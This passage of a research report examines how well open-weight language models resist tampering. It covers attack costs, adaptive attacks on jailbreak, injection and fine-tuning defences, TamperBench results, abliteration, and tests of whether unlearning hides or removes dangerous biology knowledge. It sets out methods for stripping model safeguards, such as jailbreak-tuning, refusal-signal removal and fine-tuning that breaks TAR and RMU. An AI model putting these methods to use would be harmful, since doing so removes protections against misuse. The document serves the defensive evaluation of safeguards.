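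The price could also be far lower. EconoTimes gives $2.95 an hour for the older H100, the chip O'Brien and colleagues used for the original training. An attacker who matched the speed of that training run could process the 305 million tokens in about nine chip-hours for roughly $26, in line with Casper and colleagues' estimate of tens of dollars.

The longest attacks by Zloczower and colleagues would have cost only about $10 each at the speed and price of the $234 attack. They ran for 3,375 steps of eight examples, each at most 512 tokens long, which comes to less than 14 million tokens. Almost anyone could therefore afford the attacks that broke defences in those runs, and even VAA on Zephyr has so far withstood only attacks of about that size.

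Prices also change quickly. The EconoTimes figure for the H200 had risen 14.7% in a week. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* reported an earlier increase from $36.18 to $41.61 an hour for a machine with eight H200s, and AWS now charges between $49.93 and $54.92. These increases raised the cost of the same 34 chip-hour attack from $154 to more than $210. A developer who states a budget in dollars should also give the date and the number of operations or chip-hours.

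### What the rental bill leaves out

The $234 pays for one run by someone who already has the data and knows which settings to use. O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 24,500 biology papers selected by the makers of WMDP, and researchers have to apply for access to that dataset. An attacker without access would have to assemble a substitute, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether this is a serious obstacle. Getting data is much easier for an attacker who only wants to remove refusals, because the public BeaverTails dataset contains thousands of suitable examples.

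Skilled labor also costs money. Someone has to choose the learning rate, prepare the text, notice when a run is going wrong and judge whether the finished model is useful. A specialist's pay for a week would be several times the rental bill.

The $234 cost of a single run also leaves out failed attempts. O'Brien and colleagues made four fine-tuning runs on each model, two full and two low-rank. At 34 chip-hours each, the four runs cost about $940. The attack did not restore most of the missing knowledge, so $234 is the cost of a test that the safeguard largely passed. Breaking the safeguard could cost more, or a different attack could succeed for less.

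Larger models also cost more to attack. With the same text, a 70-billion-parameter model needs about ten times as many operations, which would raise the rental cost to around $2,400 if the chips ran equally efficiently.

Even so, these amounts are small for a company that trains its own models. O'Brien and colleagues had a $476,000 computing contract for all the pretraining in their project. One per cent of that would pay for twenty attacks at $234 each. The cost of computing can therefore hardly justify a developer's decision to test a safeguard for only a few hundred steps.

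### What five failed runs can show

The attacker can also use the allowed effort to repeat an attack. The re-test of TAR showed that the same attack can fail with one random seed and succeed with another, so a failed run is only limited evidence that the next one will fail.

Suppose testers run an attack five times with different seeds, and it fails each time. If the true chance of success is *p*, the chance of five failures in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵. The usual 95% confidence limit is the value of *p* at which this falls to 5%:

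*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

If an attack fails in all five test runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. At $234 a run, the five tests would cost $1,170, but an attacker with a 45% chance per run would spend only about $520 on average to succeed. Bringing the upper limit below 5% takes 59 consecutive failures, and bringing it below 1% takes 299.

An attacker who can retry needs only a modest success rate. An attack that works one time in five has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten tries.

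Testers need to make far more attempts than the claim allows the attacker. If ten test runs all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 26%, and an attacker with that rate would succeed at least once in ten tries 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that ten tries have at most a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 585 failures in a row, which would cost roughly $137,000 at $234 per run. In general, meeting this standard takes about 58 times as many failed runs as the number of tries the attacker is allowed.

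Few testers will do this for every attack, and doing so would be a poor use of money. The calculation assumes that runs are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is reasonable when only the seed changes. It applies only to repeats of the same attack, so even 585 failures with one learning-rate schedule would be compatible with another schedule that works every time. After a few dozen repeats, testers will usually learn more from trying a different attack.

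### Ratings for safes and smartcards

Other industries already rate products by how much effort an attacker needs. For example, Qi and colleagues take the TL-15 rating for safes as a model. The rating's limits on the attacker's skill and tools carry over well to AI models.

Fifteen minutes of resistance is useful in a safe because a burglar has to work where the safe is, and each extra minute increases the risk that someone will notice. The same standard does not suit a model, because a person with a copy can work at home for months or attack a hundred copies at once. A budget for tampering therefore has to count the total work across all copies, and elapsed time is a poor measure of that work.

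Smartcards, such as the chips in bank cards, are a closer comparison because an attacker can take one away and study it in private. Evaluators certify many of them under the Common Criteria, an international standard for the security of computing products. When they find a way to break a card, they assign points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, equipment and number of cards the attack requires. They score discovering the attack and repeating it separately, then add the two scores to get the "attack potential". A card reaches a given level of resistance only if the evaluators find no successful attack that scores below that level's threshold. The rating therefore depends on the easiest attack, as the cost to break does.

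Time, expertise and equipment would all be useful in a score for open-weight models, with equipment measured mainly in chip-hours. The score would also need a category for training data. Access to samples would add no points, because anyone can make unlimited copies of the model file. Inside knowledge would add few, because the attacker has every weight and can often read a paper about the defence.

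Repeating an attack on a smartcard takes work for every new card, but once someone has altered a model, others only have to download it. The score should therefore measure only the effort needed for the first successful attack, because adding points for repeating it would make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

A smartcard can also respond to an attack, for instance by locking itself after too many wrong codes. Self-destructive defences such as CTRAP and SDD try to do something similar, but an attacker who ruins one copy loses the work put into that run and can start again from the original download.

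Banks replace their cards every few years, so they can introduce stronger chips as attacks improve. A released model's weights stay the same while computing hardware, software and public knowledge of the defence advance, so its resistance rating can only describe the attacks available when it was tested.

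## Attackers who adapt to the defence

An attacker who downloads a model can read how the developer protected it and design an attack around the protection. Researchers call this an adaptive attack. Tamirisa and colleagues concluded that TAR was the first method "robust under the rigorous red-teaming evaluation that we consider", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Qi and colleagues then studied why some attacks on TAR failed, which led them to the learning-rate schedule that consistently broke it.

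Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a rule called Kerckhoffs' principle. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) let the defender keep a small secret, such as an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker cannot extract it. The developer of an open-weight model cannot keep such a secret in the model, because the attacker has every weight.

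### Image classifiers from 2018 to 2020

The longest record of adaptive attacks comes from image classifiers. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for people to notice. To find these changes, attackers usually follow the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers all claimed resistance to attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven of the defences made the gradient useless, so the usual attacks could no longer find the misleading images, although those images still existed. The team used better ways of estimating the gradient to break six of the seven completely and the other partly.

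One of the six defences resized and padded each picture at random before classifying it. Its developers had attacked it using a few fixed patterns of resizing and padding, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a stronger attack using many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack that averaged over the random patterns, and accuracy fell to zero.

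Fine-tuning also follows gradients, so a defence against tampering can fail in the same way. The defence might make an attacker's first updates erratic but leave the dangerous knowledge in place. Qi and colleagues suspected something similar of TAR.

By 2020 nearly all developers of image defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues nevertheless broke all thirteen defences they examined, using only well-known techniques. They found that developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to change it for the new one.

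Some developers also made their attacks too complicated. One team built a detector for manipulated images and attacked it with a loss that combined four goals, using code that left out a standard step. Tramèr and colleagues instead made a strongly misleading image and moved it gradually back towards the original until it passed both of the detector's checks. On a standard set of small images, this reduced accuracy to 0%, and the detector flagged nothing.

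Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims for two of the nine defences they tested. The better of the two kept 47% accuracy under attack. It used adversarial training, in which developers generate new misleading images throughout training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. A well-designed adaptive attack can therefore distinguish a partly effective defence from an ineffective one. Even so, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), which re-tests a newer image defence, argues that after so many failures a new defence needs a high degree of evidence.

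### Jailbreak defences in 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in language models. It tested twelve defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For one of them, MetaSecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% with a fixed set of attacks to 96% with attacks adapted to the defence.

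The attacks came from several automated methods and a contest with more than 500 human participants. On a subset of scenarios used to compare the two, automated search succeeded in 69% and the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

A test of a defence called MELON shows how much attackers can gain from knowing the defence. MELON tries to catch injected commands by running the model twice under different instructions and comparing its actions. An automated search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time with no knowledge of MELON and 95% of the time when given its paper and code.

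These success rates do not apply to tampering, because the attackers changed only the text that the models read. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A tamper-resistance claim is about that difficulty, so testers also need to report how much work and computing power the easiest successful attack takes to find and to run. Once someone publishes the method, later attackers only need to run it.

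### Checking that the attack works

An attack can fail because the safeguard is strong or because the attack is weak. Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail only because someone made a correctable mistake in applying them. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of a weak attack on an image classifier. The right-hand column adapts these signs to tampering.

| Warning sign in image tests | Equivalent in tampering tests |
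|---|---|
| Allowing larger changes to the image does not raise the success rate | More harmful data or more steps do not raise harmfulness |
| An attack with no limit on the changes still fails | Very long training on plentiful harmful data still fails |
| An attack without the gradient beats one that uses it | A method without training beats fine-tuning |
| A single step beats many steps | A short run beats the best point of a long one |
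| Random search finds images that the attack missed | Randomly chosen settings beat carefully chosen ones |

Comparing with the best point of a long run matters because harmfulness can fall late in the run, as it did for VAA on Qwen3.

Researchers came to treat the absence of these signs as proof that an image defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case, so passing the checklist is not conclusive. Carlini and colleagues also warn that a completely ineffective defence could probably satisfy their own, longer checklist.

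A more direct check is to run the attack where success is known to be possible. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes such a test for image classifiers. If the attack fails even there, it is too weak. For tampering, running the attack on the undefended model would reveal bugs in the attack code, but not whether the attackers could overcome a defence. They could demonstrate that ability by breaking a defence that others have already broken, such as the one in the released TAR model.

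Testers also need the developer's explanation of why the defence should work, because it helps them choose attacks. If the developer says the dangerous knowledge is gone, testers can fine-tune the model on unrelated text and see whether it returns. Carlini and colleagues also suggest removing the protective parts of a defence and attacking what remains. If the attack still fails, something other than the defence is probably blocking it.

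### TamperBench

In TamperBench, the largest comparison of tampering attacks so far, Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defences, including TAR. For these, the team used the weights released by each defence's developers.

The team ran nine attacks on every model. Two fine-tuned it on harmless text to imitate accidental damage, and six fine-tuned it on harmful examples. Of those six, one used French text and three used jailbreak-tuning, which adds particular phrases to the examples so that the model learns to comply with harmful requests that contain them. The ninth attack left the weights unchanged and adjusted the model's internal representation of the prompt.

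For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings on each model, using earlier results to choose later combinations, for a total of 6,720 runs. The settings included the learning rate, the prompt format and the number of steps, from 16 to 1,024. The team did not search settings for the ninth attack, because each run took seven to eight times as much computation. From each group of 40 runs, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those within their 10% limit on lost capability.

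Every model's worst-case score exceeded 0.74, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning did the most harm on 14 of the 21 models, but plain fine-tuning of all the weights came close, averaging 0.82 compared with 0.84. Larger models were no safer in smaller trials, where Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct 0.93.

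The smallest models scored somewhat lower, though not because they refused more. After malicious attacks, the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model refused about as often as the 8-billion-parameter one, but its answers were less specific and less convincing.

TAR did best among the five defended models, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. After malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. But before any attack, it scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model and 10% for guessing. It lost some marks because its answers were in the wrong format, and more lenient grading raised its score to 24%.

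TAR looked stronger under a second StrongREJECT grader, averaging 0.41 after malicious attacks compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Poor answers also score low, so some of TAR's apparent resistance may just be lost ability.

### Weak and strong attacks on tuned defences

Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences into three models themselves, using the settings recommended in the original papers. No defence withstood the full set of attacks. The test might have been unfair, since the developers of several defences had planned for weaker attackers. The team therefore tuned two of the defences, Booster and a version of TAR, to resist a weak attack, which ran for at most 64 steps and used training examples of which only 2% were harmful.

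Tuning helped against that attack. On Qwen3-8B, tuned Booster lowered the StrongREJECT score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A developer who ran only this test could report an almost perfect defence. But every version of both defences scored at least 0.82 against the full-strength low-rank attack. That attack is also more realistic for an open-weight model, because someone who holds the weights has no reason to mix harmless examples in with harmful ones.

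### Standard tests and training to pass them

TamperBench adapts the settings of its attacks to each model, but it does not adapt its methods to each defence. Athalye and colleagues call an attack "adaptive" only if it is designed after the defence has been fully specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. By that definition, TamperBench is a standard set of tests. Failing it can still refute a developer's claim, but passing it is weaker evidence than withstanding adaptive attacks.

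Tramèr and colleagues offer an informal rule that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still easy to break with a different attack. They compared their own hand-designed attacks with AutoAttack, then the best automated test for image classifiers, on four defences that both had evaluated. On two of them, AutoAttack succeeded only partly, while the hand-designed attacks broke the defence completely.

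They concluded that automated tools could not replace attacks designed by hand. The later MELON result suggests this is changing, since an automated search found a better attack once it had the paper and code. A future battery could include an AI system that studies each defence before attacking it.

Developers can also train against a fixed battery of attacks, which can give a poor defence a good test score. One of the image defences from 2018 combined a new way of encoding pixels with training on a fairly weak attack. Its developers measured 80% accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30%, which was worse than the 47% that adversarial training achieved without the new encoding.

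Nasr and colleagues say that developers should not treat attacks like theirs as a target. Keeping known attacks out of training altogether would still be a mistake, because adversarial training is among the few image defences that survived adaptive attacks. The problem is using the same attacks for training and for the final test, which Carlini and colleagues advise against. Developers could train on the public battery if testers held back other kinds of attack, and not just new learning rates for a familiar one. Only the results on those held-back attacks would show whether the safeguards resist kinds of attack they were not trained on.

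### Attacks that need no training

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, attacked fine-tuning defences using two methods that require no training. Abliteration edits the weights to remove an internal signal associated with refusing, and prefilling supplies the opening words of a compliant answer for the model to continue.

One study tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct protected by TAR or by SEAM, a self-destructive defence, on three sets of harmful requests. Without an attack, the SEAM model answered at most 2% of the requests. After abliteration it answered between 73% and 96%, and its MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. Prefilling alone raised the share answered by at most nine percentage points.

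TAR held up better, but the figures are uncertain. For one set of requests, the paper reports both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same search.

Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of 96 attack settings worked on it. This favours the attacker, so they also tested fewer settings. On one set of requests, a single random setting worked on the SEAM model 4% of the time, while at least one of the 96 worked on 73% of requests. Ten settings chosen by testing on other requests reached 70%, so an attacker doesn't need to try all 96 on each request.

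*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports similar weaknesses in Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with safety built into its earliest training, and a Llama model with a self-destructive safeguard. Manipulating prompts and removing refusal signals both substantially increased harmful answers. The paper calls for tests of prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

The fix that Kuo and colleagues propose is to rehearse abliteration during safety training, much as TAR rehearses fine-tuning. They call this abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered after each attack:

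| Defence | After fine-tuning | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| TAR with ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART alone made the model more resistant to abliteration but did nothing against fine-tuning. ART combined with TAR made the model more resistant to both attacks than the undefended model, but abliteration still succeeded on two-thirds of the requests. On a smaller Gemma model, ART alone also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 0% to 11%. None of these tests used an attack redesigned to get around ART, so an adaptive attacker might do better.

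In the first three rows, abliteration beats fine-tuning. This is a warning sign that the fine-tuning attack was weak, because fine-tuning can change any weight and so could in principle produce the same edited model. Judged only by its fine-tuning result of 50.4%, TAR would look much stronger than it is.

### What a red team has to disclose

Developers have published little of this kind of evidence. In 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models were rigorously testing their models. When a developer reports that a hired red team failed to break its safeguards, readers need several details to judge how strong that evidence is.

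Readers of the report need to know what the red team knew. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human attackers the details of every defence in the system. For an open-weight model, this includes the training method, the code and the developer's explanation of why the defence works, even if the developer doesn't plan to publish them. The report also has to identify the exact version of the weights the red team attacked. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attack on an earlier version is no longer adaptive once the developer has changed the defence.

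The testers' access matters as much as their knowledge of the defence. A team that could only send prompts to the model has tested only its resistance to prompts, however much the team knew. The report should state whether the testers could fine-tune the model, edit its weights and change its activations, and which of these they tried.

Two weeks of testing could mean one person running existing software or ten specialists designing new attacks. A useful report gives the hours worked, the team's relevant experience and the chip-hours used, and separates the time spent designing attacks from the time spent running them.

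The number of attempts can change the result greatly, as the difference between 4% and 73% for SEAM shows. The report should count every run, including the failures, and give the settings. Tramèr and colleagues complain that papers on broken defences usually present only the final, successful attack, so readers cannot learn how the researchers found it or what they tried first. When every attack has failed, the record of attempts is the main evidence that the safeguards resist tampering. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates.

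Finally, the report has to include the team's reason for stopping. Suppose two teams each make 500 attempts and neither gets a model's StrongREJECT score above a threshold of 0.5. One team's best score has stayed at 0.2 for the last 300 attempts, even though the team tried several new ideas. The other team's best score has climbed steadily to 0.45 and is still rising when the contract ends. Both can report that they failed to break the safeguard, but the second result suggests that a little more work would succeed.

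The team can avoid this ambiguity by choosing a stopping rule before it begins. Carlini and colleagues recommend a doubling check, which the team could extend to its whole effort by stopping only when doubling the work, including new kinds of attack, no longer raises the best score.

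## Has unlearned knowledge gone, or is it hidden?

A red team may fail to get dangerous answers out of a model because the model no longer has the knowledge, which is what developers who use unlearning hope for. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65% to 29%, close to what guessing would earn. The training may have removed the knowledge from the weights or only stopped the model from expressing it, and the score would be the same either way. If the knowledge is gone, an attacker has to find the missing facts and teach them to the model, rather than just undo whatever is blocking it.

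Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Imagine a world in which it dated from 1949, and in which a developer trained a model and then made it unlearn the date. If unlearning removes the fact completely, the final weights should not differ from those in our world, apart from the random variation in any training run. In symbols:

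*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

Here *Y* is the true answer, *θ* is the weights before unlearning, *U* is the unlearning process, and *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so researchers look for signs that the answer is still in the model.

### How RMU works

Li and colleagues published an unlearning method together with WMDP. They first called it CUT, and later papers call it RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. It was a leading method in 2024, and it works like this:

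1. The developer collects a forget set, such as biology papers related to the dangerous knowledge, and a retain set of ordinary text from Wikipedia.
2. The developer picks one layer of the model and records the activations that the original model computes there.
3. Training pushes the activations for the forget set away from their original values, in a chosen direction.
4. The same training penalises any change in the activations for the retain set.
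5. Only the chosen layer and the two before it change.

The loss is

‖*M*′(forget) − target‖² + *α* · ‖*M*′(retain) − *M*(retain)‖²

where *M* and *M*′ are the activations of the original and the new model, and *α* sets how much the retain set counts. Li and colleagues set the target using the difference between the model's activations when a prompt calls it a novice and when a prompt calls it an expert. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe the later version, which uses a random direction instead.

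On Zephyr-7B, the method lowered the biology score from 65.5% to 29.3% but the MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%. To look for hidden knowledge, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts on a larger model. The search succeeded on the original within 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. They concluded that their method "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

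The unlearning method was designed for models that a company serves through its own interface, and the paper introducing it acknowledges that users can put hazardous knowledge back by fine-tuning. The method's design also gives reason to doubt that it removes the knowledge, because most of the network keeps its original weights.

### Recovering answers with small changes

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked the released RMU version of Zephyr-7B and two versions they trained themselves. One used NPO, an unlearning method that makes the model less likely to give particular answers. The other used DPO, a standard way to train refusals. The table gives percentage scores on the WMDP biology questions. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4%.

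| Change to the model or prompt | RMU | NPO | Refusal training (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Removing a learned signal from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Deleting a small set of weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Adding an optimised opening to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Fine-tuning on five examples from the forget set | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |

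Removing a signal from the RMU model's activations restored its original score. This is strong evidence that RMU had hidden the knowledge, because the removal involved no training and so could hardly have taught the model the answers to more than a thousand biology questions.

After unlearning with RMU, reading answers from intermediate layers recovered almost nothing, which agrees with the probe results of Li and colleagues, but the knowledge was still in the model. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that knowledge has been removed. Deeb and Roger explain that probes test for information in the activations and can miss information in the weights.

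RMU was also easier to undo than ordinary refusal training in every row of the table except the intermediate-layers one. NPO was the most resistant method in the table, though it lowered the MMLU score by six points. However, fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set restored the biology score of all three models.

### Relearning from harmless text

An attack that trains on the forget set may simply be teaching the model the facts again. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by training on text that leaves the answers out. If the model can then give the answers anyway, it probably still had them. The recovery of TAR and RepNoise models after harmless training, described earlier, is similar evidence.

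For WMDP, Hu and colleagues had a GPT model write paragraphs of general background from public articles related to 15 of the questions, and made sure that no paragraph directly answered a test question. An AI grader then scored the models' written answers to 70 questions from 1 to 10. The average score was 1.27 after unlearning by gradient ascent, which raises the model's prediction error on the forget set, and 6.2 after relearning on the background text. Some of this rise may come from better prose, since the unlearned model had been writing near-nonsense.

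A small experiment suggests how harmless text can have this effect. Hu and colleagues trained a Llama model to memorise lists of names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". The model again produced "Mark" in all 100 tests if the pair had appeared seven times in each original list, but in none if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made each name less likely without breaking the link between them, so retraining on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

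How much knowledge returns depends on the text used for relearning. In the same experiment, gibberish brought the pair back 9% of the time and lists of women's names 20%. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that shared sentence structure explains more of the effect than shared topic, and that varying the structure of the forget set during unlearning consistently reduces the effect. A tester who tries one harmless dataset and recovers nothing may have picked text with the wrong structure. Results also depend on how the tester questions the model. With RMU, Hu and colleagues easily recovered answers to multiple-choice questions but could not get the model to complete sentences.

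### The held-out-facts test

Deeb and Roger devised a test that allows much longer training without teaching the answers. The developer makes the model unlearn a set of facts that can't be worked out from one another. The tester splits them at random into two groups, *T* and *V*, fine-tunes the model on *T* and measures its score on *V*. Because the facts in *T* don't help with those in *V*, a score above chance has to come from knowledge still in the weights. Training on *T* can recover that knowledge because the unlearning suppressed both groups in the same way, so undoing it for *T* tends to undo it for *V*.

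The experiments tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, using facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. Each test retrained the unlearned model on 628 questions (*T*), then compared its score on 157 others (*V*) with that of the original model after the same retraining. Among unlearned models that had lost at most 5% of their score on other material, retraining recovered at least 88% of the original's score for every method. Even when RMU had reduced general performance to the level of guessing, retraining still restored a high score on questions about the years of events.

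An example with invented numbers shows how to read such a result. A developer unlearns 500 facts, each with a four-option question, and a tester puts 400 in *T* and 100 in *V*. After retraining on *T*, the models get these scores on *V*:

| Model | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 80 |
| Similar model that never learned the facts | 30 |
| Unlearned model, result A | 76 |
| Unlearned model, result B | 32 |

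The model that never learned the facts scored 30, and the original model scored 80. The share of the knowledge that retraining recovered is the retrained model's score minus 30, divided by the 50-point difference. Result A gives 92%, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the facts. Result B gives 4%, as we would expect if the unlearning had removed them. A score of 55 would be ambiguous, because the unlearning might have removed half the facts, or the retraining might have recovered only half of what was hidden.

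Deeb and Roger divide by the original's score without subtracting a floor, so result B would count as 40% recovery although almost nothing came back. Subtracting the floor would lower their 88% to about 80% if the original scored 65% and the floor were 25%. With 100 questions, the sampling error is about nine points either way, so result B does not rule out that a fifth of the knowledge remains.

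Deeb and Roger also taught Llama random birthdays for made-up names and then made it unlearn them. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, about what guessing would give, but RMU's rate was still high. A developer who tests unlearning on freshly taught facts, as many researchers do for convenience, could therefore greatly overestimate how well the method works. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) similarly reports that models that handle both images and text forget pretrained knowledge more slowly than fine-tuned knowledge.

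The test can also miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on *T* might leave *V* hidden. Deeb and Roger tried to create a hard case by making a model hide some people's birthdays while still giving others. Its score on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. That is encouraging, but a method designed to defeat the test might hide knowledge more effectively. The test also needs separate facts, so it is of little use for skills such as programming.

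### Eight methods under eleven attacks

Che and colleagues checked whether the problem was limited to a few methods. They applied eight methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved the model at eight points during training with each method, and added the released TAR model, for a total of 65 models. They tested each model against five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering.

Representation rerouting, which redirects the model's internal representations of dangerous text, was the best of the eight methods at removing biology answers while preserving other abilities. It cut the model's biology score from 70% to 26%. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. A developer who had tested only prompts could have reported that the knowledge was almost completely removed.

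Fine-tuning for at most 16 steps on at most 128 examples removed more than 30 points of protection from every method that kept the model useful. TAR resisted best, reaching 36%, but with the loss of fluency already described. These attacks often trained the model on biology papers, so they don't separate knowledge it already had from knowledge it newly learned as cleanly as the held-out-facts test does. But a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and that little training is unlikely to have taught the model that much biology.

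Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well the attacks worked across the models, so a tester doesn't need to run every known attack. But fine-tuning on biology text followed a different pattern from the other attacks, so a tester cannot estimate its effect from their results.

These experiments are also the basis for using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what prompts might achieve. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. It also matched or beat a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on 60 of them. All 65 models came from one base model, and most were snapshots of the same few training runs, so the count makes the evidence look broader than it is.

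### When relearning is new learning

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that some of these tests add knowledge to the model. They trained Phi-1.5 on some of the questions from a set about invented authors, which was created after the model. Its score then improved on questions about other authors in the set, whom it had never encountered. The questions must have shared patterns that made the answers easier to guess.

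This is why the example above includes a model that never learned the facts. Deeb and Roger had such a control only for the birthdays, where it scored at most 31.2%. For the years, general knowledge and WMDP questions, they relied on choosing facts that seemed independent. Shared patterns may therefore explain part of the recovery, but they could explain all of it only if they raised the score of a model that had never learned the facts almost to that of the original model.

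Feng and colleagues also question the optimised prompt opening that Łucki and colleagues used. It was 100 tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could carry roughly 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits of information. That is enough to specify the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions, which takes about 1,430 bits. This doesn't show that the opening contained the answers, since Łucki and colleagues fitted it to only six questions, but information could also have come from the original model, which the method used. Recovering the knowledge by removing a signal from the activations is better evidence that it was hidden, especially as Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't need the original model.

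A model can also relearn quickly because it has kept related knowledge. Someone who knows virology well but has never read about a particular virus will pick up the details faster than a beginner, and so may a model with good general knowledge of biology. Fast relearning is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge without a comparison. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, compares unlearned models with one retrained without the forgotten images. The unlearned models recovered less than the retrained one on pictures of handwritten digits, but more on pictures of faces. Without the retrained model, a tester could not have told which recoveries were suspicious.

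Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because a defence may only obstruct fine-tuning, as Qi and colleagues suspected of TAR. Deeb and Roger ran their test on RepNoise with a wide range of training settings and reached a score as high as the best they could get with the original model.

### Distilling into a fresh model

Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone, so they knew what each had learned. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically in both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the model originally trained on Korean learned it much faster. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs but differ in what an attacker can recover, so testing outputs alone cannot establish that knowledge has been removed.

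A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This suggested a defence in which the developer unlearns the dangerous knowledge in the usual way, then uses distillation to train a fresh model to imitate the result. The fresh model copies the behaviour but doesn't inherit the old weights where the knowledge was hidden.

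Training a fresh model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − *α*) · unlearned weights + *α* · *β* · random noise

A larger *α* destroys more of the old weights, so the damage takes more computation to repair, and *β* sets the strength of the noise. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computation needed for retraining. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

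Those results come from small models and from subjects that are easy to separate, such as two languages or two kinds of arithmetic. Dangerous biology overlaps much more with ordinary biology. When Lee and colleagues applied a milder version to WMDP on Gemma-2-2B, the model relearned more slowly than after unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They attribute this to the short distillation, which used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. A developer with more computing power may do better, and one who already plans to distil a model can add unlearning beforehand with little extra computation.

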